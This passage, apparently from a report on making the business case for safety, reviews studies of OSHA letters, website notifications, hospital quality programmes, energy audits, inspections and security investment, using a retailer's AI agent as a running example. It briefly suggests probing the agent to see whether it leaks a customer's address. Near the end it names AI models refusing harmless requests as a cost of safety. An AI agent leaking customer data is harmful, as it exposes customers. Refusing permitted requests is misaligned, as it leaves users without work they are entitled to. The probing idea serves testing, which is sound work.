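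The U.S. Department of Labor's *Using Behavioral Interventions to Help Employers Resolve Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Citations* (2017) reports on a trial that randomly selected which local OSHA offices adopted the new process. The process raised the share of employers who responded by 3.9 percentage points in the first phase and by 5.4 points in the second, which left out the phone call. Referrals to debt collection fell by 4.4 points in the second phase, equivalent to about 1,000 fewer cases a year.

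The two phases took place at different times, so the gap between 3.9 and 5.4 points could have other causes and does not show that the phone call put employers off. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the clearer letter and the postcard, because offices adopted them together.

The new process didn't lead more employers to certify that they had corrected their violations. Employers counted as responding if they signed a settlement, paid the penalty or contested the citation, all of which they could do without fixing the hazard. Some may have fixed the hazard without sending in the paperwork, so workplaces may still have become safer. But the number of firms that answer a regulator's letter could be a misleading measure of an AI safety campaign, since a retailer could return a form about its AI agent without ever testing the agent.

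### A legal argument that did better

Researchers can often check from outside whether a firm has fixed a cybersecurity or data protection problem. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Max Maass and colleagues ran an experiment on 4,754 websites with a data protection fault that exposed their owners to legal liability. They told owners about the fault by letter or email, wrote as either computer scientists or legal scholars, and presented the fault as a matter of either privacy or legal compliance. They then checked the websites again to see whether the fault had been fixed.

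Of the owners notified, 56.6% fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of those who heard nothing. The legal argument increased repairs, especially in a letter from legal scholars, which led 76.3% of owners to act. Only 33.9% did so after an email from computer scientists about privacy. The sender and the medium also differed between these two messages, so framing alone does not explain the 42-point gap. A legal warning is also more believable from a legal scholar, so an argument's effect may depend on who makes it.

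The legal argument made a difference here, while OSHA's fear brochure did no better than the others. This may be partly because the researchers had found an actual fault on each owner's website, whereas the brochure described a danger that any workplace might face. Owners could also repair the fault cheaply and quickly. The warning about liability probably told some of them something new about the law, so it gave them information as well as a different emphasis.

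The retailer's employee could copy this approach. Before asking for a full test, she could spend an afternoon trying to get the AI agent to reveal a customer's address. If it does, she can tell her manager that their own system has a fault that may break the law. That should be more persuasive than saying that similar systems sometimes have such faults. But the manager might then fix that one fault and do nothing more.

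### Climate stories on Facebook

Luederitz and colleagues found a clearer difference between arguments, but used a much weaker measure of behaviour. They interviewed 13 owners of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses about why they had acted on climate change, and most had several reasons. Professional editors then wrote three versions of each owner's story, in which the owner wanted either to make money, to help the community or the environment, or to meet a personal challenge. The facts about the business stayed largely the same, so this was close to pure emphasis framing.

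For ten days in the spring of 2021, Luederitz and colleagues ran short summaries of the stories as Facebook advertisements in English and French. Each summary had a photograph of the owner and a button linking to the full story. The advertisements made 94,712 impressions and drew 540 link clicks, or about 0.57%. The odds of a click were 1.54 times as high for the two kinds of non-monetary story as for the monetary ones (95% interval 1.09 to 2.17).

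The difference is small in absolute terms. If each kind of story accounted for a third of the impressions, about 4 people in 1,000 clicked on a monetary story and between 6 and 7 in 1,000 on a non-monetary one. The non-monetary stories weren't all moral appeals, since some featured owners who simply enjoyed a challenge. An employee who told her manager that no competitor had ever tested an AI agent so thoroughly would be appealing to the same kind of motive.

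A click is only a sign of interest, and may depend more on how appealing the story is than on whether the reader considers the investment worthwhile. A story about a baker who worries about her children's future is probably more appealing than one about a baker who cut her heating bill, even to a reader who would install a new oven only to save money.

It is also unclear how many of the readers ran a business. Facebook doesn't require people to state their occupation accurately, so the researchers targeted Canadians with an interest in at least one of eight topics. Topics such as "small and medium enterprises" should have reached many owners, but others, such as "shop local" and "sustainability", would also have reached customers and environmentalists. These people might well prefer a story about protecting nature, which would make the non-monetary stories look better than they would among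 owners. Owners who had shown no interest in any of the topics would not have seen the advertisements.

Another problem is that the researchers let Facebook's delivery algorithm influence who saw which story, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Such algorithms choose an audience for each advertisement partly by predicting how people will react to it. If the algorithm showed the community stories to people who click on a lot of advertisements and the money stories to people who rarely do, the community stories would get more clicks even if everyone liked the two equally.

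The researchers say they had no reason to expect this to favour any kind of story, and they confirmed that the three audiences were similar in age. But people of the same age can differ greatly in how often they click, and Facebook doesn't reveal which interests led it to show someone an advertisement. The interval of 1.09 to 2.17 allows for chance but not for this kind of bias. Because its lower end is so close to 1, even a modest bias could explain the whole difference.

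Messages about money did worst on Facebook, while Safety Pays had the highest request rate in the OSHA trial, although the OSHA result could easily be due to chance. If both patterns are real, the reason may be whose money was involved. The Facebook stories were about another business owner's profit, while the Safety Pays message was about savings for the reader. Facebook users were also asked only to read something, whereas OSHA asked employers to let a stranger inspect their workplace and to fix the problems he found, which gave them more reason to think about the cost.

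## Observational studies of adoption in hospitals and other industries

The OSHA trials mostly counted requests and replies over a few months. Observational studies of adoption can cover thousands of organisations over many years, and some record how thoroughly each organisation implemented what it adopted. But these studies don't randomly assign hospitals to hear about savings or about patients' lives. When a hospital director explains why her hospital adopted a programme, she may be describing what persuaded her or making sense of a decision that had other causes.

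### Gains and losses in American hospitals

In the late 1980s, American hospitals began to adopt total quality management (TQM), a system from manufacturing for reducing errors and improving processes. If a nurse gives a wrong dose, for example, a team traces the drug's path from the doctor's order to the bedside, counts the errors at each step, changes the step that causes the most, and counts again. Fewer errors could mean fewer injured patients, lower costs, and a better reputation, so hospital leaders could adopt TQM for different reasons.

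The usual theory of how such practices spread goes back to Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities. On their account, early adopters have a problem that the practice solves, while later adopters want to look like a properly run organisation. In 2009 Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss argued that the two motives are compatible. A pioneering hospital can hope both to save money and to be admired for it, and a hospital that has watched its neighbours adopt TQM can fear both losing business to them and looking backward. They argued that leaders instead shift over time from pursuing gains to avoiding losses, which in Dutton and Jackson's scheme are the marks of an opportunity and a threat respectively.

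Kennedy and Fiss tested this with a national survey of American hospitals from the early 1990s, when some hospitals had used TQM for years and others were just starting. The survey asked adopters how important various reasons had been in their decision. Kennedy and Fiss took reasons about financial or social gains as evidence that leaders had seen an opportunity, and reasons about avoiding losses as evidence that they had seen a threat. They compared these answers with when each hospital had adopted TQM and how extensively it was using it.

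Hospitals whose leaders had seen an opportunity tended to adopt TQM earlier than those whose leaders had seen a threat. The opportunity group also carried it out more extensively. If the framing caused that difference, the retailer's employee should talk about what her manager stands to gain from testing the AI agent, because a frightened manager might buy the test and then do as little as possible with the results. Whether she talks about money or reputation would also matter less than whether she talks about gains or losses.

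The finding fits poorly with Dutton and Jackson's prediction that threats prompt the larger internal changes, and better with the idea that threatened organisations become rigid.

But the later hospitals may have felt threatened because they faced a real threat. In the early 1990s the main American hospital accreditor was building quality improvement into its standards, so a hospital without a programme had more to lose than it would have had a few years before. If so, their leaders were responding to a real change in incentives, which presenting TQM more positively would not have altered. Early adopters had also had more time to spread TQM from one department to the next. Researchers can adjust for that head start statistically, but it is harder to adjust for whatever made some hospitals enthusiastic in the first place. For example, a director who already believed in measuring errors would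 adopt TQM early, call it an opportunity and implement it thoroughly, regardless of how it was presented to her.

Biased recall could also explain the result. Leaders answered the survey after adopting TQM, and those whose programmes were going well may have been more likely to remember TQM as an opportunity. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt TQM and it takes hold in half of them for reasons unrelated to framing. If 80% of the leaders in those 50 hospitals later recall an opportunity, compared with 40% of the others, the survey would link opportunity framing to success even though framing had no effect.

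| What leaders recall | Programme took hold | Programme stayed shallow | Share that took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opportunity | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| A threat | 10 | 30 | 25% |

In this invented case, opportunity frames appear to more than double the chance of thorough implementation, even though they had no effect. To tell this apart from a real effect, researchers would have to survey leaders before they decided and follow up later.

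### Copying the standard form

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, had earlier studied the same wave of adoption using survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. They focused less on leaders' stated reasons than on which version of TQM each hospital used. A hospital could customise TQM by choosing practices that suited its own problems, or it could adopt the package that had become the norm.

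Hospitals that adopted total quality management (TQM) early customised it and became more efficient. Later adopters used the standard version, which gained them legitimacy (others accepted them as properly run). Hospitals could learn from their contacts at other hospitals how to adapt TQM while it was new, but once a standard version existed, they learned from the same contacts what to copy.

Westphal and colleagues thought early adopters wanted efficiency, whereas Kennedy and Fiss thought they also wanted to look good. Both studies could be right about late adopters, since a hospital that is afraid of looking outdated has good reason to copy the standard package exactly.

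Inferring motives from what a hospital did avoids relying on people's flattering memories of their own motives, but it can confuse a sensible business decision with a wish to conform. A late adopter might copy the standard version of TQM because other hospitals have already found out what works, and copying is cheaper than experimenting. The study also doesn't show that anyone changed a hospital's behaviour by offering it a different argument. Early and late adopters heard about TQM in different years, from different people, when different amounts were known about it.

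The same argument for AI testing may therefore lead firms to do different work at different times. A retailer that tests its agent before anyone else has no template, so its engineers have to ask what could go wrong with that particular agent and its customers. Five years later, when every retailer has a testing certificate, an employee could win approval just by saying that competitors have one. The manager might then buy the cheapest test that comes with a certificate.

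### When adoption and practice come apart

In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that the offices, plans and programmes outsiders expect of an organisation often conflict with the requirements and deadlines of its daily work. Under their theory of decoupling, an organisation can satisfy both demands by creating the expected programme and keeping it separate from the work. A hospital, for example, might appoint a quality director and publish a policy while its wards order and deliver drugs as before. The organisation then avoids close inspection, because measuring results would expose the gap between the programme and the work. Some AI companies have been accused of something similar.

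A hospital can copy a standard TQM programme and use every part of it, so copying alone is not decoupling. Decoupling becomes likely when outsiders reward the announcement and can't see whether the organisation follows through. In 1998, James Westphal and Edward Zajac described a clear case among large American companies that were adopting long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to performance over several years. Share prices tended to rise when a company announced a plan, even if it never used the plan. They rose more when the company said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders' than when it said the plan would help attract and keep talented managers.

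That is a framing effect on investors, and it gives a company a reason for its wording that has little to do with why it adopted the plan. A researcher who later collected those announcements would find many companies citing shareholders' interests, and might conclude that concern for shareholders leads companies to adopt incentive plans.

Adoption can also shape the business case that later adopters hear. Mark Zbaracki's 1998 study, which AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* summarises, used in-depth interviews to compare what organisations said about TQM with what they did. Zbaracki found that managers heard success stories about TQM, used them to promote their own programmes, and then passed on mainly the successful parts of their experience, so the next organisation heard an even rosier account. The business case also helps to spread the programme in this cycle,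 so a survey of managers at the end of it will pick up both effects.

### What European employers say about safety

The largest body of stated reasons for adopting safety measures comes from workplace safety. *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), reports on the latest wave of the ESENER survey. Between May and October 2024, interviewers surveyed 41,458 workplaces with at least five employees in 30 countries. According to OSHwiki, they spoke to the person at each workplace who knew most about how it managed safety and health risks.

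In the EU, 87% of surveyed workplaces said that fulfilling a legal duty was a major reason they deal with health and safety, about the same share as in 2014 and 2019. Workers' expectations came second and avoiding fines from the labour inspectorate third, ahead of reputation and productivity. A presentation by Monreal, of the Basque government, gives shares for all five reasons, apparently from the survey's 2019 wave.

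| Major reason for addressing health and safety | EU | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling a legal duty | 88% | 79% |
| Meeting workers' expectations | 81% | 64% |
| Avoiding fines | 79% | 75% |
| Maintaining reputation | 77% | 56% |
| Maintaining or increasing productivity | 66% | 40% |

Productivity, the item closest to a business case about costs, came last, 22 percentage points behind legal duty, though two-thirds of workplaces still named it. Employers could name any number of major reasons, and most evidently named several, so the figures don't show which reason would have been enough on its own. The list also has no item for preventing injuries, so employers who acted for that reason had to choose another, perhaps meeting workers' expectations.

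The table may overstate how much the law influences budget decisions, so it is weak support for leading with the law. The person who knows most about safety management is often not the person who approves the budget, and a safety officer whose job exists because of a directive is likely to think of the directive. Legal obligation is also an easy answer to give an interviewer from a government survey, since few people would tell a safety agency that the law was a minor consideration.

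Employers' stated reasons seem to be a poor guide to what causes them to act, since countries where more employers cite the law do not always have higher compliance with it. EU law makes risk assessment a central duty, and 76% of EU workplaces said they carry out risk assessments regularly. Denmark had the smallest share citing legal duty, at 68%, while Portugal and Sweden had the largest, at 97%. Yet Danish workplaces were more likely than Portuguese or Swedish ones to assess their risks regularly.

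In Monreal's figures, Spanish employers were less likely than the EU average to cite any of the five reasons, yet in 2024 Spain led all 30 countries in regular risk assessment, with 95% of workplaces saying they did it. Only 6% of Spanish workplaces relied mainly on their own staff for the assessments, compared with 84% in Sweden. EU-OSHA points out that some countries may oblige employers to hire outside services, and that using them doesn't indicate the quality of an assessment. But outside assessments may be less likely to become part of daily work, since a consultant who visits once a year can produce a report that nobody on the shop floor reads.

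Comparing a handful of countries is inconclusive because they differ in their laws, industries and unions. The comparison over time has fewer of these problems. The share of EU workplaces that had received a visit from a labour inspector in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024, while the share citing legal duty barely changed. Employers may feel bound by the law whether or not anyone checks, or they may give the same respectable answer in every survey, in which case their answers wouldn't help much in predicting how they would respond to weaker enforcement.

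When workplaces that didn't assess their risks regularly were asked why, about 80% said they already knew the hazards, and 78% said there were no major problems. EU-OSHA wonders whether these workplaces have fewer problems or are less aware of them. The retailer's manager could sincerely give the same reasons for not testing her AI agent. But if her firm has never tested it, she has had little chance to find out what is wrong with it, so her confidence would be as much a result of not testing as a reason for it.

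ESENER also relies on employers' own reports of what they do. The *ESENER 2019 overview report* warns against reading the answers as a measure of legal compliance. Respondents who want to appear law-abiding might exaggerate both their respect for the law and their risk assessments, which would make the two seem connected.

Even honest people can be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Records of American energy audits suggest that something similar happens in factories, although a manager choosing safety equipment has more time and more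 at stake than a shopper.

### Savings that factories turned down

*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) draws on a record of what each firm knew about a project before deciding whether to adopt it, which the hospital studies and ESENER lacked. The record comes from the Department of Energy's free assessments, in which engineering students and their teachers tour a plant, measure such things as lighting levels and air leaks, and write up their recommendations. Six to nine months later, they telephone to ask what the plant has done.

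The study covers 38,920 recommended projects at 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost about $7,400 and was expected to save about $5,600 a year, and the average payback period (cost divided by yearly savings) was 1.29 years. Plants adopted 53% of the projects. The ones they turned down would have cost $186 million in total and saved an estimated $117 million a year.

Anderson and Newell compared projects within the same plant, so a plant's general willingness to spend can't explain why plants responded more strongly to cost than to savings. A 10% rise in up-front cost lowered the chance of adoption by a little over 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% rise in yearly savings raised it by about 0.6 points. A typical project would need roughly 14% more in yearly savings to make up for a 10% higher price, whereas 10% more would be enough if plants weighed cost and savings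 consistently.

The researchers also estimated the longest payback period each plant would accept, and the median was 1.2 years. For a project that lasts ten years, that is like requiring a return of about 80% a year. Suppose the retailer's test were a one-off expense of 400,000. Yearly savings of 350,000 would repay it in 1.14 years, just within the median limit. Yearly savings of 250,000 would take 1.6 years and usually fail, although over five years they would total more than three times the cost.

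Financial attractiveness didn't fully determine adoption, however. Plants adopted only about 70% of projects that would pay for themselves almost at once, and still adopted about 30% of those with a nine-year payback period. Price seems to have mattered partly because of firms' procedures. Earlier surveys of these firms found that projects of $10,000 or more often had to go through the capital budget, where they faced closer scrutiny than small projects paid for from the maintenance budget. A safety test might therefore be easier to get approved if it were split into two parts, each small enough for the manager to approve herself, although she could then buy one part and forget the other.

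Managers may have been right to discount the auditors' estimates, which left out some costs, such as stopping a production line or assigning a busy engineer to the work. Earlier studies of energy programmes run by utilities found that actual savings were typically only 50 to 80% of the predicted amount. If the same was true here, the average project would have taken between 1.6 and 2.6 years to pay for itself, rather than 1.29.

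When plants rejected a project, the auditors recorded why. From 1991 to 2000 the most common answer, given for 27% of projects, was that the plant was still considering the project. High initial cost, lack of staff and cash flow each accounted for about 7% of answers. Some managers cited "bureaucratic restrictions". Anderson and Newell could classify up to 93% of the rejections as economic, up to 82% as institutional and up to 58% as a matter of financing, because many answers were vague enough to fit all three categories.

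A recommendation's position in the list affected adoption, although it was not among the recorded answers. In *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013) studied more than 100,000 recommendations to over 13,000 firms in the same programme. They found that moving a recommendation one place down the list reduced adoption as much as raising its average up-front cost by at least 17%. For a test priced at 400,000, that would be like adding at least 68,000 to the price.

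This is the closest evidence in these records to an effect of presentation alone, since moving an item down a list changes neither its cost nor its savings. But the auditors didn't order the list at random. They may have put first the projects they thought a plant was most likely to carry out, for reasons the database doesn't record, so some of the 17% may reflect their good judgement. The study supports the general claim that presentation affects firms, but because it examines the order of items rather than the reasons given for them, it doesn't show whether a moral argument would have done better than a financial one.

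Muthulingam and colleagues found that firms captured about 3.4% more of the available energy savings, for the amount they chose to invest, when the list of recommendations started with the projects that paid back fastest. They also found that each extra recommendation reduced overall adoption of savings by about 1.1%. An employee proposing a dozen AI safety measures would want the most important one at the top, even if another pays back faster.

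Blass, Corbett and colleagues (2014) studied 5,779 of these recommendations to 752 firms and found that plants adopted more of them when a top operations manager took part in the assessment. Involving top managers without an operational role made little difference. Operations managers may be better at seeing how a project would work, or firms whose top operations manager takes part may already be keen to save energy.

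Anderson and Newell couldn't say how many projects the plants would have carried out without any audit, though comments in the database suggest the number was fairly small. Some of those comments describe plant managers who already knew a project would pay for itself and used the audit to convince their superiors, a form of issue selling. This seems to have worked because the audit came from someone other than the manager.

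### Forty-four years of German debate

In all these studies, firms decide within a few years. An argument that many people repeat for decades could also change which reasons sound acceptable. *Vocabularies of Motive for Corporate Social Responsibility* (Lohmeyer and Jackson, 2023) traced this process in Germany from 1970 to 2014, using reports by business associations, state agencies, unions and nongovernmental organisations.

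Following the sociologist C. Wright Mills, the researchers treated motives as vocabulary, meaning the answers a group will accept when someone asks why. They did not try to find out whether these answers reflected what people privately wanted. They sorted the answers into moral, relational, and instrumental reasons. Moral reasons appeal to ethical principles, relational reasons concern a firm's ties with workers and others it affects, and instrumental reasons include the business case.

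Over the period, the business case became the dominant reason German firms gave for their responsibilities, and moral and relational reasons became marginal. Germany's unions, employers and government have a long tradition of settling matters together, so one would have expected firms to explain their responsibilities in terms of those relationships instead.

Lohmeyer and Jackson explain this with a concept from political science, the "coalition magnet", an idea that attracts groups with different interests. The idea must be vague enough for each group to interpret in its own way and attractive enough that they want to, and someone with resources must promote it. The business case met all three conditions. A business association could take it to mean that firms would behave well without new laws, and an environmental group that firms would finally have a reason to listen. Business and the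 state formed the coalition, and civil society groups joined later, as they found it harder to keep to moral or relational arguments.

Critics of business arguments fear this pattern, but the documents can't show that it made German firms behave any worse, because they come from associations and ministries and don't measure what firms spent on safety. Firms may even have done more once the language suited them. Over those 44 years, German companies also faced more international competition and governments came to rely more on markets. These changes could have made business reasons more popular and moral ones less so, without either kind of reason affecting the other.

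In the researchers' account, influence ran both ways between the policy and the reasons given for it. Business and state actors used the vocabulary to advance interests they already had, so to that extent the reasons followed from the policy. But once the coalition existed, other groups had to argue in its terms to be heard.

Moral arguments for safety matter most when a measure doesn't pay for itself. A union that has always argued that workers deserve protection can still make that argument when protection is expensive. A campaign group that has spent ten years telling retailers that safe AI attracts customers will find it harder to ask them for a test that customers won't notice.

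## Studies of whether safety measures pay for themselves

A safety measure may save society money without saving the firm money, because others bear much of the cost of injuries. Workplace injuries and illnesses cost the United States nearly $250 billion in 2007. Workers' compensation, the insurance that American employers buy to cover injured staff, paid 21% of that, according to UPI's *Taxpayers, worker pay for most work injury* (2012). Workers and their families bore half, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Half of Workplace Injury and Illness Costs Are Borne by Injured Workers* (2015), and health insurers and governments paid the rest.

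Suppose a machine guard costs $20,000 and prevents one injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate the full cost of such an injury at about $53,500, so the guard saves society much more than its price. But an employer who bears 21% of the injury's cost saves only about $11,200, and so loses about $8,800 by buying the guard. Under the decision rule, the employer buys it only if it gives other people's losses more than about a fifth of the weight it gives its own.

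Employers bear different shares of the cost of injuries, so the same promise of savings may be true for one firm but not another. Injuries stop production and force firms to train replacements, and workers' compensation doesn't cover those losses. But if an insurer charges every small workshop in an industry a similar premium, the insurer keeps most of the savings when one workshop installs a machine guard.

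### Random inspections in California

OSHA promised employers savings of this kind in its "Safety Pays" brochure. Some of the best evidence on whether these savings exist comes from California, where a 1993 mandate required the state's safety agency to choose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that the agency had picked for random inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that it hadn't. All were single-site firms in dangerous industries. The study paired each picked firm with one in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size.

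The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the logs employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so a workplace can look more dangerous after an inspection.

The published intervals for injuries and their cost appear to be in logarithms, which convert to the percentages below.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% interval |
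|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The study's results make a fall in employment of more than about half a percent unlikely. The results on sales are much less precise and don't rule out an 8% fall, which could wipe out a small manufacturer's profit. Inspected firms were slightly less likely to close by 2006 (4.4% against 5.6%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

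The U.S. Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence as only moderate, although Levine (2012) called randomisation the "gold standard" when testifying to Congress about the study. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its sample, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit. However, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

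Workers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year at these firms, so a 26% cut saved an employer about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. In testimony, Levine raised this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by adding two to five dollars of indirect costs for every dollar of compensation, a multiplier taken from an insurer's survey of executives. Six weeks before that testimony, Harvard Business School's press release, *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012), had said that inspected firms saved an average of $355,000. Levine's own estimate of the savings to society as a whole, including workers' lost earnings, was about $230,000.

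The study didn't measure what employers spent on fixing hazards, so none of these figures subtracts that spending. Factories in the American energy audits typically wanted their money back within 1.2 years. A manager with the same limit who counted only savings on compensation would spend at most about $7,900 on fixing hazards. The study is therefore good evidence that compulsory safety work did firms no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that a manager trying to save money would have chosen to do it.

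### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied OSHA's federal inspections, this time with the full list of workplaces OSHA could inspect. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rates, and when a local office couldn't visit everyone on its list, software picked workplaces at random. Employers didn't know they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) cites this alongside the 9.4% fall in California as evidence that the benefits aren't limited to one state.

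The two studies agree less closely than those figures suggest. In the analysis that the federal study's researchers planned in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, being selected for an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% and actually being inspected reduced them by 4% (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study.

Part of the gap arises because OSHA also inspected many of the workplaces not chosen in the first lottery. By the fourth year after selection, it had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others under the programme. Averaged over the five years, the share inspected differed by about 50 percentage points between the two groups, so a 3% difference in injuries would imply a fall of roughly 6% per inspection. The published figure of 9% also covers a longer period than the 4% figure.

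A separate federal trial was too small to be conclusive. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, estimated that a warning letter plus an inspection lowered injury rates by about 7%, but the interval ran from a 25% fall to a 10% rise. The results are consistent with both California's and no effect.

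The studies suggest that a modest fall in injuries is likely. Evidence for the much larger fall in costs comes only from California, because the federal researchers counted injuries and not claims. They had also planned to report on sales and employment, but left those results out of the 2023 paper. Arnold Ventures says the researchers found no significant effect on either.

An inspection that prevents 2.4 serious injuries is worth about $128,000 to society and costs OSHA about $3,400. An employer that received 21% of the $128,000 would gain about $27,000 and would have to pay for the repairs out of that.

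### Hospitals that earn more when surgery goes wrong

In medicine, a safety measure can lower a firm's income, apart from the cost of the measure itself. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen, Lane and colleagues, 2013) examined 34,256 operations at a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. About 5% of patients had at least one major complication. The researchers calculated each patient's contribution margin, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with treatment, such as drugs and supplies.

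| Patients | Margin without complications | Margin with complications |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare (mostly people over 65) | $1,880 | $3,629 |
| All patients | $7,642 | $15,726 |
| All patients, after fixed costs | $1,013 | −$6,422 |

Harvard University's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013) describes the margin on privately insured patients with complications as 330% higher than on those without. It was 3.3 times as high, which is 230% higher. The margin was higher because of how insurers paid. Many private insurers paid more for each extra day or service. Medicare paid a set price for each type of case, but put many cases with complications into a better-paid category. Complications lowered the margin on patients who paid their own bills and on those covered by Medicaid, the programme for people with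 low incomes.

The last row of the table shows the opposite result because it includes each patient's share of fixed costs, such as the building and permanent staff. Preventing a complication doesn't reduce those costs. A hospital with empty beds should therefore look at the contribution margin, which excludes them, and will lose money by preventing complications in privately insured patients.

When a full hospital prevents a complication, it can give the bed to another patient sooner. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes Following Implementation of a Medicare Pay-for-Performance* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that complications lengthen a stay by 9.7 days. If so, a complication in a privately insured patient brings in about $4,000 for each extra day. A new privately insured patient without complications brings in more per day if the stay lasts four days or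 less. The same surgical checklist could therefore earn money for a busy hospital and lose it for a half-empty one.

Patients who develop complications are often sicker to begin with, so preventing a complication wouldn't necessarily lower the figure for a patient from $55,953 to $16,936. The study also covers a single hospital group, and the Boston Consulting Group helped fund it. But if a nurse promises the finance director that a checklist will save money, the director can check that claim against the hospital's accounts, and at some hospitals it will be false.

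### What happened when the payment rules changed

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain preventable complications. Lee and colleagues studied 398 hospitals and found no measurable effect on infections from catheters, according to AHRQ's *Effect of nonpayment for preventable infections in U.S. hospitals* (2013). The incentive was tiny. *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012), a post on an infection-control blog, cites an estimate that the policy would cost American hospitals a total of about $1.1 million a year for six conditions, or a few hundred dollars per hospital.

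In *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a published debate, supporters of such penalties point out that infections fell in the two years after the new rule. Lee and colleagues also found that rates were improving, but they found no evidence that the rule had caused the improvement.

Kim and colleagues found more encouraging results for surgery. They compared operations covered by the policy with gallbladder and appendix operations, which it didn't cover. Surgical infections fell by 0.3 percentage points and hospital costs by 8.1% relative to the comparison group, but blood clots and deaths didn't improve. Half of the difference in infections came from a rise in the comparison group rather than a fall in the targeted operations, and neither change was statistically significant by itself. About two-thirds of the difference in costs also came from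 a rise in the comparison group. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the targeted operations would have followed the same trend as gallbladder and appendix operations without the policy.

Medicare later began to penalise the quarter of hospitals with the worst complication rates. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) found no significant effect on infections after two of the targeted operations.

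From 2014, Maryland capped each hospital's total budget, so treating a complication added to a hospital's costs but not its income. The state also ordered hospitals to cut avoidable complications by 30%. In *Assessment of Costs and Care Quality Associated With Major Surgical Procedures*, Aliu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared Maryland with three other states. They report that complications fell by 11% for heart bypass surgery and by 2% or less for four other operations, and that the cost of a bypass rose by $6,236 less than in the other states. The cap and the order took effect together, so the study can't separate their effects.

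Another approach is to make hospitals pay for what happens after patients go home. CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, a compulsory Medicare programme for selected regions that began in January 2026, holds hospitals responsible for the cost and quality of surgical care until 30 days after discharge. *The introduction of a value‐based reimbursement programme* reports that providers under a similar bundled payment in Stockholm said they had a strong incentive to deal with complications themselves, because otherwise they would have to pay another provider to do it. In the decision rule, these policies raise s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm, which can make a previously false business case true without any change in its wording.

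### How much security is worth buying

A company that holds customers' data also bears only part of the harm when it fails to protect them. Economists who study computer security usually start from a model that Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002. In the model, a firm chooses the amount z that makes this expression as large as possible:

(v − S(z))L − z

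Here v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, S(z) is the chance after it spends z, and L is the loss from a breach. The firm should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

The result is easy to derive for one of the model's two kinds of breach function, in which each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. This function is S(z) = ve^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The best amount to spend is ln(kvL)/k, which is a share ln(x)/x of the expected loss, vL, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x equals e (about 2.718). If x is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, so it can be right to neglect even its most vulnerable data if spending on protection reduces the risk too little.

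According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many other breach functions. But in 2006 Jan Willemson constructed functions for which the best investment exceeds the limit. The limit can also fail when a measure removes the risk entirely if fully implemented but does nothing if half implemented. A firm facing an expected loss of 100,000, for example, should be willing to pay 90,000 to eliminate the risk.

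The original model counts only the firm's own losses. If the retailer would bear 120,000 of the 1,200,000 in expected harm from its AI agent, it should spend at most about 44,000 on prevention under the model. Counting everyone's losses would raise that limit to about 441,000. A consultant who uses the model to justify a security budget could therefore give the firm sound financial advice and still leave its customers badly protected. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added losses to outsiders and found that these could justify further spending of up to 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. Society would want the firm to spend this extra amount, but the firm has no financial reason to do so.

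The gap is even wider for an AI accident large enough to bankrupt the developer. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond that point L stops growing for the company but keeps growing for everyone else.

### The safety tax and InstructGPT

For an AI developer, the safety tax can mean releasing a model later, using more computing power for each answer, refusing some harmless requests, or scoring lower on difficult tasks. Some safety work adds little to this tax because it also improves the product.

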